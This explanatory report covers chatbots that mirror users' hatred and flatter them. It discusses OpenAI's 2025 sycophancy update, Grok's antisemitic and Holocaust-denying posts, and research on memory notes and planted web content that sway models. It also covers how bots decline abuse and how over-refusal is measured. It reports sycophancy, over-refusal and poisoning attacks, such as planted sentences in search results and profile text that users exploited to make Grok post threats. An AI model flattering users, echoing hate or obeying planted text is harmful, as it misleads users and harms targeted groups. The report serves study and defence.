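A ChatGPT update in April 2025 showed how a faulty feedback signal can get through testing. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* confirms that the company uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes to shape its models' behaviour. The update added a new reward based on those votes, along with other changes. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept the model from being too eager to please. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger.

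The update had done well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and a small trial suggested that users liked it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and the company decided to trust the users. The trial was a poor check on the votes because it relied partly on the same kind of votes. Users who reward a bot for agreeing with them during training will probably do the same in a trial.

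The update was about flattery, but a bot that learned to share its users' prejudices could pass the same tests. Hateful messages are also rare in ordinary use, so a small trial may contain hardly any. A developer needs a separate, fairly large set of hateful conversations, including politely worded ones. If a bot joins in with 1% of hateful messages, a test with 100 of them has a 37% chance of missing the problem. With 500, the chance is below 1%.

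OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the model's behaviour problems were clear, and that night the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to let behaviour problems block a release even when user trials look good, and to give more weight to testers' impressions.

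One of the main advantages of training in batches is that the developer can return to an earlier model, but this only restores the weights. The conversations and votes that caused the problem are still in the log, and any notes the bot saved about its users remain too. To keep the same data out of the next version, the developer needs a record of which conversations went into each batch.

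## Mirroring hate from the conversation, memory and public posts

A chatbot may still repeat users' hatred even if its developer restores an old model or keeps users' chats out of training. Its context can include hateful messages from the current conversation, notes from earlier conversations and strangers' posts.

### Why hateful context leads to agreement

People online often answer a hateful comment with approval or with another hateful comment, so a model trained to continue their writing gives such answers a fairly high probability. Further training and the system prompt can lower that probability, but their effect has to outweigh that of the text already in the conversation.

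In *Just Say No*, Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) measured how often early chatbots agreed with offensive comments. They collected 2,000 Reddit threads and had two models, DialoGPT and GPT-3, add a reply to each. Crowdworkers then judged which comments were offensive and which earlier comments each one agreed with. People agreed in 42% of their replies to offensive comments, compared with 13% of their replies to safe ones. Both models were almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one. The crowdworkers often disagreed about which comments agreed with which (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.22), so the exact percentages are uncertain.

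The researchers suspect that people who dislike an offensive comment mostly don't answer it, so the share of Reddit users who held the offensive views may be lower than 42%. Suppose 1,000 people read an offensive comment and 100 of them agree with it. If 30% of those 100 reply and 5% of the other 900 do, the thread gets 30 replies that agree and 45 that don't. Agreement then makes up 40% of the replies, although only 10% of the readers agreed. When a model is trained on the thread, its training data leaves out the readers who didn't reply.

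DialoGPT's developers left threads with offensive phrases out of its training data, but it still insulted people and agreed with insults. Only 3% of its offensive replies contained profanity, compared with 66% of offensive replies written by people.

Baheti and colleagues tried two ways of steering DialoGPT. In one, they fine-tuned it on replies that their classifiers had marked as safe and neutral. In the other, they trained it with labels for different kinds of reply and then asked for the safe, neutral kind. Human judges compared the resulting models and Facebook's BlenderBot on 250 offensive threads. The table gives percentages of replies.

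| Bot | Agreed | Disagreed | Neutral | Offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 21.2 | 7.2 | 71.6 | 26.0 |
| DialoGPT, fine-tuned on safe and neutral replies | 17.2 | 8.4 | 74.4 | 18.4 |
| DialoGPT, steered with labels | 21.6 | 9.2 | 69.2 | 22.8 |
| BlenderBot | 26.0 | 14.4 | 59.6 | 13.6 |

Fine-tuning reduced offensive replies by 29% and agreement by about a fifth, but the fall in agreement was only ten replies out of 250 and could easily be chance. BlenderBot was the least offensive of the four but agreed the most, often opening with "I know right?", so its training in empathy evidently did not teach it when to withhold sympathy.

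Newer models mirror hate much less, at least in English. *Toxicity Red-Teaming* (2025) sent toxic messages to five of them in languages used in Singapore. Most gave few hateful replies, and the fewest in English. The rate was higher in some other languages, reaching almost 10% for Mistral in Malay and 15% in Tamil for SeaLLM, a model specialised in Southeast Asian languages. Putting two examples of hateful exchanges into the context first raised the rate for every model and every language.

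Safety training therefore makes chatbots less likely to mirror hateful context but does not fully prevent it. Few users supply ready-made examples, but a long hostile conversation can have the same effect once the bot has joined in a couple of times. The best models of late 2026 are newer than those tested here and may well resist better.

### Grok in July 2025

xAI's chatbot Grok answers people publicly on the social network X, so hateful posts are often part of its context. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and gave itself a nickname based on his name. Some of the Nazi references appeared when nobody had asked for anything of the kind, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI paused Grok's replies that evening and later apologised.

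xAI said the cause was an update, made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, to software that handles a request before the model receives it. The update accidentally restored old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. In an explanation quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), the company said its staff ran experiments to see which instructions produced the bad replies, and identified three. One encouraged Grok to be blunt and not to fear offending "politically correct" people. Another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post, and the third told it to reply like a human and be engaging.

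These instructions could combine to produce hateful replies. If a thread mocks an ethnic group, an instruction to reflect its tone encourages Grok to mock the group too. The instruction not to fear giving offence removes a reason to hold back, and people who enjoy the mockery would probably find more of it engaging. xAI said that the instructions had made Grok ignore its core values in some cases and reinforce hate speech already in the thread. Grok might have mirrored some of that speech without being told to, but here the operator had instructed it to match the thread's tone.

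This account explains the replies in hateful threads better than the unprompted ones. If Grok answered a harmless post with a Nazi reference, it can't have picked that up from the post's tone. The instruction about giving offence may have been enough to cause it, or Grok may have drawn on other posts. On 9 July Elon Musk, who owns xAI, said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which doesn't explain the unprompted replies either.

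### Old code or the published prompt

Many observers blamed a different set of instructions, in the Grok system prompt that xAI published on GitHub. PolitiFact reports that over the 4 July holiday weekend, the company told Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. On the morning of 8 July, before xAI paused the bot, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported a change to the prompt.

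eWeek notes that the offensive posts appeared to start only after xAI changed the published prompt, between Sunday and Tuesday. This fits both explanations, because the upstream update went live late on Monday. A good test would be to look for hateful replies from before 11 p.m. that night, since the old code could not have caused them.

The published prompt was probably not the only cause. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* quotes the revised prompts, which still allowed politically incorrect claims if Grok had empirical evidence for them. If that permission had been enough, similar floods of hateful replies should have continued. eWeek reported that xAI had deleted the permission, but the two articles may describe prompts for different models, because xAI replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 on 9 July. Still, xAI had an obvious interest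 in blaming stray code instead of a deliberate choice. The Decoder calls xAI's explanation a flimsy excuse and says the underlying problem was Musk's wish to build his politics into the bot.

Outsiders could verify the posts, the pause and the changes to the published prompt, but they could not inspect the upstream code, repeat xAI's experiments or find out how its training had affected Grok's behaviour. If xAI's account is true, the published prompt did not contain all of Grok's instructions, which limits what readers can learn from it.

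xAI said that it had removed the old code and restructured the system to prevent further abuse. Its revised prompts told Grok to treat viewpoints from X users as biased too, and to ignore users who demanded a partisan answer to a political question. They also told it not to engage directly with people who seemed to be manipulating it.

Grok's hateful output resembled Tay's, and in both cases users provoked at least some of it. According to xAI, Grok's came from instructions and posts in its context, so the company could stop it by changing the context. But Tay may also have stored users' phrases and reused them with other people.

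### Grok after July 2025

In November 2025 Grok posted a reply in French that denied that gas chambers were used to murder Jews at Auschwitz. The reply appeared to confirm claims by a French neo-Nazi previously convicted of Holocaust denial, according to Scottish Legal News' *Elon Musk’s AI chatbot investigated for Holocaust denial*. It stayed up for three days and had more than a million views. Newsday reports that Grok later called the reply wrong and cited the historical evidence, and that it answered correctly when the Associated Press tested it. Grok may have mirrored the post it was answering, but this is a guess because X offered no clarification.

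IBTimes UK (2026) reported that in August 2026 users exploited Grok's access to their profiles to make it publicly post a baseless accusation against Musk and a call for violence against him. Grok apparently repeated text the users had written in their profiles. Tay had the same "repeat after me" problem ten years earlier, but with text from users' messages.

Paris prosecutors added the Holocaust denial to an existing investigation of X. Berry (2026) reports in *France* that police searched the company's Paris office on 3 February 2026 and that prosecutors summoned Musk. According to DW, prosecutors also called employees as witnesses for late April and said the investigation would continue. X had earlier described the investigation as "politically motivated", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

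Other official action over Grok mostly concerns sexualised images. Two US state attorneys general have sued over them, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026), and Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) discusses the European Commission's investigation into them. In October 2026 the British regulator Ofcom said it was still concerned about how X handled illegal hate, but its Grok inquiry followed reports of deepfakes, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have published a finding on Grok's hateful replies.

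### How a saved remark comes back

A chatbot with memory can carry a user's prejudice into later conversations as easily as a harmless preference. Suppose a user complains to it that people from the next town are dishonest. When the conversation ends, a language model extracts short notes from it, and the software stores one that reads "believes people from the next town are dishonest". A month later, the user asks whether to refuse a tenant from that town. The software searches the notes, finds this one and adds it to the context, usually in a list of things to know about the user. The model then has a hint about which answer the user would like.

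Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, tested how much such notes matter. They used 200 moral dilemmas in which people strongly agreed on the right choice. For each, a language model invented a principle that could lead someone to the wrong choice, and two more played a user who believed in the principle and an assistant. The researchers then put the dilemma to a new model, either with the whole conversation in its context or with only the notes that a commercial memory system had extracted. Their measure of sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of being right) was:

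sycophancy = answers that switched to the user's wrong view / answers that were right without any context

When given the whole conversation, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 switched to the user's view in 5.7% of cases. When given notes from a memory system called Mem0, which averaged only 47 tokens, it switched in 41.2%, or about 78 of the roughly 190 dilemmas it had answered correctly. The rate was 34.3% with MemOS and 18.1% with Zep, two other memory systems. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 1.6% with the whole conversation to 40.2% with Mem0, and Kimi K2.5 reached 69.8%.

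The researchers mainly blame the extraction step. Mem0 took its notes from what the user had said and left out the assistant's objections, so a chatbot could argue well against a user's prejudiced view and still save only that view. When the simulated assistant criticised the user's view instead of supporting it, the later sycophancy rate hardly changed with Mem0 (42.1% instead of 43.7%). With Zep, which keeps more of what the assistant says, the rate fell from 24.8% to 15.7%.

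If the user accepted the criticism, however, Mem0's rate fell to 6.9%. When a model had originally chosen the wrong answer and the user held the right view, memory led the model to the right answer in 72–87% of cases. Memory evidently makes models follow the user, whether the user is right or wrong.

These conversations were artificial. The later question always concerned the belief in the notes, so the increase would surely be smaller across everything a person asks. The study also didn't test hatred, and safety training may make models harder to sway on hatred than on an ordinary dilemma.

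Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used real conversations instead. For two weeks, 38 US students asked a chatbot their everyday questions, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the person asking was at fault in any way. The first column of figures gives the percentage of sycophantic replies without context, and the others give the estimated change in percentage points.

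| Model | No context | With past conversations | With a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36 | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73 | +4 | +16 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41 | No significant change | No significant change |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | +12 | +45 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61 | +25 | No significant change |

For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it summarised, as in Bensal and colleagues' study. But the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues think the instruction may have mattered more than the user's details. GPT-5.1 did not become more agreeable when given a profile. GPT-5.2, a later model in the same series, did badly with Mem0's notes, so this resistance may depend on the question and on how the software presents the notes.

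Jain and colleagues also had two of the models explain political topics. The explanations moved closer to the participants' own views only when the model had inferred those views from their conversations. A chatbot may therefore start catering to a prejudice even if the user hasn't stated it. The effect was modest, at up to half a point on a four-point scale.

### Posts by strangers

A week after Grok's July failure, users asked Grok 4 for its surname. It had none, so it searched the web and found a viral joke about the nickname it had given itself, Willison reports. Deleting the original posts could not remove the joke, because other people were now repeating it. xAI added an instruction that Grok should base its replies on its own analysis and not on beliefs that past versions had stated.

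Search can also bring one powerful person's opinions into a chatbot's answers. When users asked Grok 4 what it thought about a controversial topic, it sometimes looked up Musk's posts on X to align its answer with them, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025).

In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) measured how much a few words by a stranger can influence a research agent's answer. These agents split a question into many web searches and write a report from the results. Across 176 questions on 11 topics, 17–23% of the pages that three open-source agents retrieved came from sites where anyone can post. The agents often found the same few pages however a user worded the question, so a single altered page could affect many answers.

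The researchers did not post anything online. Their software intercepted the search results and added a sentence of about 13 words, promoting something that did not exist, to the summary of one page. The attack could work only if the agent's searches found that page:

P(report mentions the promotion) = P(search returns the page) × P(mention, if it does)

For the most vulnerable agent, the rate was 0.606 × 0.506, or about 31%. Across the three agents, the altered page came up in 57–76% of runs, and 38–51% of the reports in those runs mentioned the invented product or place, so 22–37% of all runs produced a report that mentioned it. When the agents read whole discussion threads, the rate was still 18–31%, although the added text made up less than 4% of what they retrieved.

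The topic made a large difference. All the agents were fairly willing to recommend an invented roadside assistance company, but one never mentioned the invented cryptocurrency. The study didn't test hateful content. An agent might well reject a slur in a forum post but accept a false crime statistic about immigrants, which looks much like any other factual claim. These agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model, so the rates may be lower for current products.

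### Marking and limiting what the bot reads

One defence is to label users' text as material to assess, and to tell the model not to treat it as fact or as an example of how to write. xAI took this approach when it told Grok to assume that viewpoints from X users were biased, but it published no measurements of the effect. Bensal and colleagues measured the effect of a similar warning about saved notes, which told the model that the notes might be opinions or misconceptions and that it should judge each question as a neutral observer. They also tried changing what the memory system stored. The table shows how often the model adopted the user's wrong moral view, and how accurately it answered separate questions about past conversations.

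| Version of Mem0 | Adopted the user's view | Correct answers about past conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| Warning about the notes | 26.5% | 72.6% |
| Notes also taken from the assistant's turns | 20.3% | 75.2% |
| Summaries instead of notes | 12.8% | 75.7% |

Changing what the software saved worked better than the warning and did not make the bot remember less. But neither change is ready for use. The version that included the assistant's turns often recorded the assistant's objections as the user's opinions, and the summaries could not handle new information that contradicted old information. Notes that record both sides correctly ("the user said this, and the assistant disagreed for this reason") would probably be better, but the researchers did not test them.

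A developer can also screen notes before saving them. An abuse detector would catch slurs but would probably miss a calmly stated prejudice against people from the next town. Bensal and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict which notes would lead the model to a wrong answer, and most did poorly. A stricter rule may be more reliable. The bot would save practical preferences, such as a liking for short answers, but never opinions about groups of people. This would make the bot only slightly less useful, although nobody appears to have measured how well the rule works.

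A chatbot can match a user's language, formality and message length without matching their contempt. The best evidence for limiting tone-matching comes from xAI, which found through experiments that the instruction to reflect a post's tone was one of the causes of Grok's failure. But the company did not publish figures for each instruction, so it's unclear how much removing that one alone would have helped.

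For web searches, the strictest defence is to block sites where anyone can post. When Zhang and colleagues did this with one agent, it used 10.2 sources per question instead of 12.5, and the average quality score of its reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They warn that this score mostly reflects how well the model writes and could miss the loss of useful first-hand advice. Still, blocking these sites seems worthwhile on subjects where hateful misinformation is common, though it isn't an option for a bot like Grok, which people use to discuss posts on X.

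Screening individual pages was less successful. A standard method filters out unnatural text, but the planted sentences read more smoothly than ordinary forum posts, so it would have kept them and deleted honest comments. Asking a language model to check every page would have increased the number of model calls by 33–61%, or by 7–11% if it checked only pages from sites open to public posting. The researchers calculated these increases but did not measure how many planted sentences such a check would catch.

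### Long conversations and public replies

As a conversation gets longer, the user's messages and the bot's replies fill more of the context, and the system prompt becomes a small part of it. Developers can periodically restate the bot's character and limits near the latest message. This is easy to do and plausible, but there is little direct evidence that it works. Jain and colleagues found that long, unrelated conversations made Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic by 15 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 9, which suggests that length alone can weaken good behaviour in some models. A developer with access to the model's internal activity could also use persona vectors to detect when its character is drifting. Restating bad instructions, such as Grok's, would have made the behaviour worse.

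Tests should cover these conditions too, because a model that behaves well in a fresh chat may not do so after a month of stored notes. *OP-Bench* (2026) tests models with memory on exaggerated value claims that invite agreement, and on false versions of their stored memories. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) compares a model's answers with no profile, with the user's own profile and with a very different person's. If the other person's profile raises agreement as much as the user's own, the model is reacting to the presence of a profile rather than its contents.

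A bot that posts publicly needs a final check on each reply, using a detector that takes both the reply and the post it answers as input. This was hard in 2021, when Baheti and colleagues' best classifier had an F1 score of 71 for offensive comments and 53 for telling agreement from disagreement. Current language models can probably do better. Looking for replies that seem out of place doesn't help much. In Zhang and colleagues' study, a manipulated report was more similar to the clean report on the same question than clean reports on related questions were to each other.

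Even an imperfect check would be worthwhile. Because hateful replies are rare, most of the replies it withheld would probably be harmless, but users would only have to ask again or wait for a person to approve the reply. Some hateful replies would still appear. Grok's Holocaust denial stayed up for three days, so the company would also need staff who can remove such replies within minutes.

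## How a chatbot should decline

A final check can stop a chatbot from sending something hateful, but the chatbot must then either reply with something else or stay silent. A good reply refuses the hate without turning away somebody who needs help. Ideally it would also make further abuse less likely, though there is much less evidence about which replies do that.

### Eight replies to one message

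Suppose a user asks when the last bus leaves and the bot gives the wrong time. The user asks again, calls the bot a useless machine, and adds that somebody from Easthaven must have built it because everyone there is stupid. This message contains an insult to the bot, a demeaning remark about a group and a fair request. The bot could answer it in at least eight ways.

| Strategy | Possible reply |
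|---|---|
| Ignoring the abuse | "The last bus leaves at 10.40." |
| Changing the subject | "Where are you travelling to tonight?" |
| Joking | "I'd miss the bus too if I relied on me." |
| Stating a limit | "I won't insult people from Easthaven." |
| Showing empathy | "I'm sorry. A wrong time is really annoying when you have a bus to catch." |
| Arguing back | "My mistake tells you nothing about the people of Easthaven." |
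| Warning | "If the insults continue, I'll end this chat." |
| Ending the conversation | "I'm ending this chat. You can start a new one." |

Ignoring the insult to the bot does little harm, but ignoring the remark about Easthaven could look like acceptance, especially on a public network where people from Easthaven may read the exchange. An empathetic reply is even riskier if the user can't tell what the bot is sympathising with, as BlenderBot's replies to offensive comments showed.

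A bot can also combine strategies. The best reply here probably apologises for the wrong time, gives the right one and uses one short sentence to decline the remark about Easthaven. But most experiments have tested the strategies separately, and on abuse of the bot rather than hatred of other people.

### How voice assistants answered harassment

In 2017 almost 8,000 people signed a petition asking Apple and Amazon to make Siri and Alexa push back against sexual harassment, according to Quartz's *Apple and Amazon are under fire for Siri and Alexa’s responses*. Amazon said it had already given Alexa a "disengagement mode" that spring. In this mode, Alexa answered sexually explicit questions by saying that it was not going to respond, or that it wasn't sure what outcome the person expected.

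In *#MeToo*, Cercas Curry and Rieser (2018) tested a wider range of systems. They wrote 35 prompts based on real messages to a chatbot in a university competition, ranging from questions about the bot's gender to sexual insults and demands. They sent these repeatedly to 11 systems, including Alexa, Siri, Google's assistant and Microsoft's Cortana, and to six sex chatbots for comparison. Two annotators sorted the 689 replies by strategy.

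The commercial assistants mostly avoided the issue by saying nothing, claiming not to understand or offering search results. They often answered questions about their gender but cooperated less as the messages became more offensive. Siri was an exception and usually told the user off for an insult. Across all the systems, only about 6% of replies were polite refusals.

Chatbots that had learned from conversations did worse. Many of their replies made no sense, and some were flirtatious or returned the insult. The researchers' own model also gave flirtatious replies, although they had removed profanity from the Reddit conversations it learned from. They concluded that biased data was not the problem. "Please tell me more about that!" is a friendly answer to most remarks but sounds flirtatious after a sexual one.

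That conclusion is a little too strong, because a filter for swear words can leave plenty of flirting in the data. But it fits Cheruvu and colleagues' later finding with Optimus that deleting bad examples does not teach a chatbot what to say instead.

Cercas Curry and Rieser worried that people who get used to harassing a bot may treat other people worse, though they did not think the bot itself needed protection. They also noted that some replies from bots with female personas reinforce stereotypes of women. The first concern rests partly on research into violent video games, which is rather indirect evidence. The second applies even if no user changes their behaviour, because the company chose the reply.

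### How people rated the replies

Cercas Curry and Rieser (2019), in *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents*, then asked people which replies were appropriate. They extended the set of prompts to 109 and collected 2,441 replies. In all, 472 crowdworkers rated the replies by whether they would be acceptable behaviour at work. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and excluded workers who mostly gave high ratings to the sex chatbots.

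| Reply | All raters | Aged 18–24 | Aged 45 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal | 0.480 | 0.479 | 0.485 |
| No answer | 0.445 | 0.453 | 0.440 |
| Saying it doesn't know | 0.429 | 0.409 | 0.463 |
| Joke | 0.429 | 0.427 | 0.308 |
| Telling the user off | 0.423 | 0.417 | 0.437 |
| Changing the subject | 0.414 | 0.424 | 0.392 |
| Playing along | 0.408 | 0.409 | 0.426 |
| Flirting | 0.344 | 0.343 | 0.369 |
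| Insulting the user back | 0.341 | 0.355 | 0.364 |

Raters in every age group scored polite refusal highest, but the oldest liked jokes much less than everyone else. Men and women gave similar ratings. Ratings also varied with the type of abuse. Evasive answers scored 0.483 after a sexual demand, slightly better than polite refusals, but only 0.376 after a question about gender or sexuality.

Most of these differences are small. Polite refusal was rated 0.057 higher than telling the user off, about a third of the typical spread between individual ratings. The age comparison is based on only 190 people. A standard suited to the workplace may not suit a companion app, where a cool refusal could seem out of character. Still, assistants rarely used the reply people liked best. Cortana refused politely 17% of the time and Alexa only 2%.

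These raters were onlookers, so their opinions don't show how an abusive user would react. *Empathy Is All You Need* (2020) studied people while they were being abusive. Each of its 98 participants directed insults, threats or swearing at three voice agents in turn. One agent avoided the abuse, one showed empathy and one counter-attacked. After each conversation, participants reported how guilty, angry and ashamed they felt, since guilt and shame may lead people to stop. The researchers favoured the empathetic response.

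The two results don't conflict, because Cercas Curry and Rieser had no category for empathetic replies and the later experiment had no separate agent for polite refusal. But participants in the later experiment abused the bots because the researchers had told them to. Cercas Curry and Rieser had already criticised a 2019 study by Chin and Yi for this, since people who follow instructions are not genuine abusers. Feeling guilty in a laboratory also doesn't show that someone would behave better at home.

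The evidence on whether telling users off works is mixed. Cercas Curry and Rieser cite one study in which it did not reduce abuse of animated teaching agents, and another in which it reduced hate speech on Twitter.

All these experiments are dated, because the assistants of 2018 mostly chose from prepared replies, whereas a current model can write a reply that fits the user's message. People might rate a well-written joke or a specific apology differently from the stock phrases in these studies.

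### What current models do under repeated abuse

In *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in July 2026, recording the models' behaviour rather than people's opinions of it. Each conversation began with a harmless request for help with coding, facts, planning or writing. Over five messages, the simulated user moved from a neutral tone to frustration, an insult, personal abuse and sustained abuse. Each model went through 48 conversations, half in English and half in Chinese.

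Three AI judges labelled every reply. They distinguished a bot that said it was leaving for good from one that withdrew but left the user a way to resume. They also noted whether the bot did any work on a task and whether it objected to the user's tone. For replies to the fifth message, the table gives the percentage with each label. A reply could have several labels.

| Model | Left for good | Stepped back | Did some work | Objected to the tone |
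|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65 | 17 | 65 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 88 | 15 | 98 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21 | 25 | 23 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50 | 25 | 13 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 6 | 79 | 75 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31 | 23 | 25 | 23 |
| Grok 4.5 | 0 | 29 | 92 | 75 |
| Qwen3 Max | 27 | 35 | 33 | 38 |

GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5 mostly objected to the abuse and kept working. Both Claude models always said that help was still available but usually stopped providing it. Gemini ended the conversation half the time, typically with a brief statement that it was doing so, and never mentioned the user's tone. Someone who got that reply might not realise what they had done wrong.

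For a user with a real problem, objecting and then continuing to help is the most useful of these responses. But the low figures for work may exaggerate how unhelpful some models were, because the judges saw only the last message and its reply. If that message contained insults but no clear request, the model may have had little work to do.

Human coders agreed fairly well with the AI judges about which replies were final exits (an F1 score of 0.84), but less well about which were stepping back (0.64 to 0.68). When the models left, they did so no earlier than the fourth reply. Final exits made up only 4 of the 384 replies to the fourth message and 62 of the 384 replies to the fifth.

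This experiment also concerned abuse of the bot. A model that responds patiently to insults aimed at itself might still be too patient with insults aimed at a religion, so developers need to test both kinds of insult separately.

### Trying to change the user

Some researchers have wanted chatbots to do more than decline. For *Taming Toxic Talk*, they worked with the moderators of seven large Reddit communities. Between August 2023 and April 2024, they contacted people after a comment had broken a community's rules and Perspective API had scored it as toxic. They invited these people to have an unpaid chat with a bot about their online behaviour. Of the 893 who agreed, some were in a control group and did not chat with the bot.

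In the first wave, the bot first asked why the person had written the removed comment. Depending on the group, it then explained what was wrong with the comment, told a story about the harm such comments do, or appealed to the community's rules. Many people became defensive, and several found the bot condescending. For the second wave, the researchers made the bot more casual and had it open with a broader question, either about what makes an online conversation productive or about something the person had done online and was not proud of.

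Conversations in which people reflected on their behaviour rose from 12% to 34%, while hostile ones fell from 29% to 11%. Some people apologised or asked for advice. Not everyone who reflected regretted their behaviour, and one participant admitted that they enjoyed being able to vent "from the safety of a keyboard".

The broader opening may not be the only reason for the improvement, because the researchers also changed the invitation. About 20% of people accepted the first version, which referred to the removed comment, and about 9% accepted the second, which mentioned only how they interacted on Reddit. The people who accepted the second version may have been calmer to begin with. Later participants also talked to a newer model.

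Talking to a bot did not measurably improve behaviour. *Taming Toxic Talk* compared people's comments in the four weeks before and after the removal. In both waves, those who had talked to a bot did not differ significantly from the control group in average toxicity, share of toxic comments or whether moderators removed another comment. The study could have missed a small effect, but the pleasant conversations clearly made the bots seem more effective than they were.

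A likely explanation is that the best conversations were with people who seldom posted anything toxic and so had little room to improve. People with a more toxic history were much more likely to be hostile to the bot. Others may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear, or meant to change but failed.

A second experiment, which the ADL supported, had a better result. ADL's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* describes 1,224 American adults who believed at least one of six such theories. They explained their belief and their evidence, and rated their confidence. The researchers then randomly assigned them to three groups. One group talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, instructed to argue against the belief with facts. Another discussed working from home with the same model. The third only read a notice calling the belief a dangerous conspiracy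 theory.

The factual conversation reduced belief substantially compared with the other two conditions. It also improved views of Jews among people who had started with an unfavourable view. Evidence worked better than a bare label, which is a good reason for a chatbot to answer a false claim about a group with facts as well as a refusal.

The ADL-supported experiment measured what people said they believed, not what they posted, so it doesn't contradict the Reddit results. Its participants had also given reasons that the bot could address, while somebody who merely calls a group stupid has given none. And they had agreed to take part in a study, whereas the Reddit users had just had a comment removed by a moderator. A chatbot should probably argue when a user makes a factual claim and seems willing to discuss it, and otherwise decline briefly.

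### Ending the conversation

In August 2025 Anthropic let two of its models end chats. According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025), the feature is for extreme cases of persistent abuse or harmful requests. Claude may use it only when the user asks it to end the chat, or when several attempts to redirect the conversation have failed and there is no hope of a productive exchange. Anthropic has instructed Claude not to use it if someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

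The user can't send new messages in a closed chat but can open another one immediately. They can also edit an earlier message and continue from there, so they don't lose a long conversation.

Anthropic introduced the feature mainly out of concern for "model welfare", because an AI system might have interests that matter morally. The company says it is highly uncertain whether Claude has any. In tests before release, Claude Opus 4 tended to avoid harmful tasks, showed what Anthropic calls "apparent distress" with users who sought harmful content, and often ended such conversations when it could. These tests are weak evidence of feelings, since a model trained to refuse harmful requests would probably behave the same way even if it had no feelings.

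Critics have attacked this reasoning, particularly since Anthropic also banned needless cruelty towards its models in November 2026. The A.V. Club mocked the ban in an article titled *Anthropic updates policies to outlaw "abusing" its imaginary friends*. Goa (2026), in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects*, notes that Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, and Pope Leo XIV have both rejected the premise that AI could be conscious. Goa also points out that Anthropic has published no figures on how often Claude ends chats. This criticism is more practical, because without such figures outsiders can't tell how many people the feature cuts off by mistake.

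Anthropic's main response to cruelty under the new rule is still to end the chat, both on its website and in its programming tool Claude Code, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12*. The rule does not explicitly mention bans, according to Sood (2026) in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, so NEWStalk 870 overstated it by telling its audience that cruelty would get users banned. A ban is still possible, because Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows the company to suspend or terminate access for any suspected violation. The policy also forbids using Claude to promote hateful behaviour, which protects people whether or not Claude has interests.

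Closing a chat also has a benefit that does not depend on model welfare, because the next chat starts without the hostile messages in its context.

The penalty is mild, since a troll can start again within seconds. This makes it weak against determined trolls, but reasonable when the model may have misjudged someone. The exception for people at risk is important because a person in crisis may well be abusive, and would be among those most harmed if the chat suddenly closed.

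Other companies' models, including Gemini, GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek and Qwen, also produce replies saying that they are leaving the conversation. But Guey and colleagues tested only the text of the replies. Unless the surrounding software closes the chat, the user can send another message. Alexa's disengagement mode similarly declined a question without locking the user out.

### People who report, study or suffer hate

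A bot that declines hate too readily will also turn away moderators, historians and victims who have to quote it.

Developers can measure this over-refusal with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Guey and colleagues cite XSTest as one such test. The measure is simple:

over-refusal rate = harmless requests declined / all harmless requests

A test of when a chatbot declines is most informative when the developer pairs each harmless request with a hateful one about the same text. For example, the harmless request might ask the bot to explain why a hateful leaflet persuaded its readers, and the hateful one might ask it to write a more persuasive version. Suppose there are 200 such pairs, and the bot declines 190 of the hateful requests and 30 of the harmless ones. The developer has to report both that the bot declined 95% of the hateful requests and that its over-refusal rate was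 15%.

An average refusal rate can also hide differences between groups. If 100 of the harmless requests came from researchers and 100 from victims, researchers might get 2 of the 30 refusals and victims 28. This could easily happen, because a frightened person is more likely to paste in a threat without explaining why. The test should therefore include badly worded requests and report results for each group separately.

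Counting outright refusals isn't enough, because a bot may say that it wants to help, recommend a helpline and never answer the question. Guey and colleagues' distinction between offering help and doing the work would help identify such replies.

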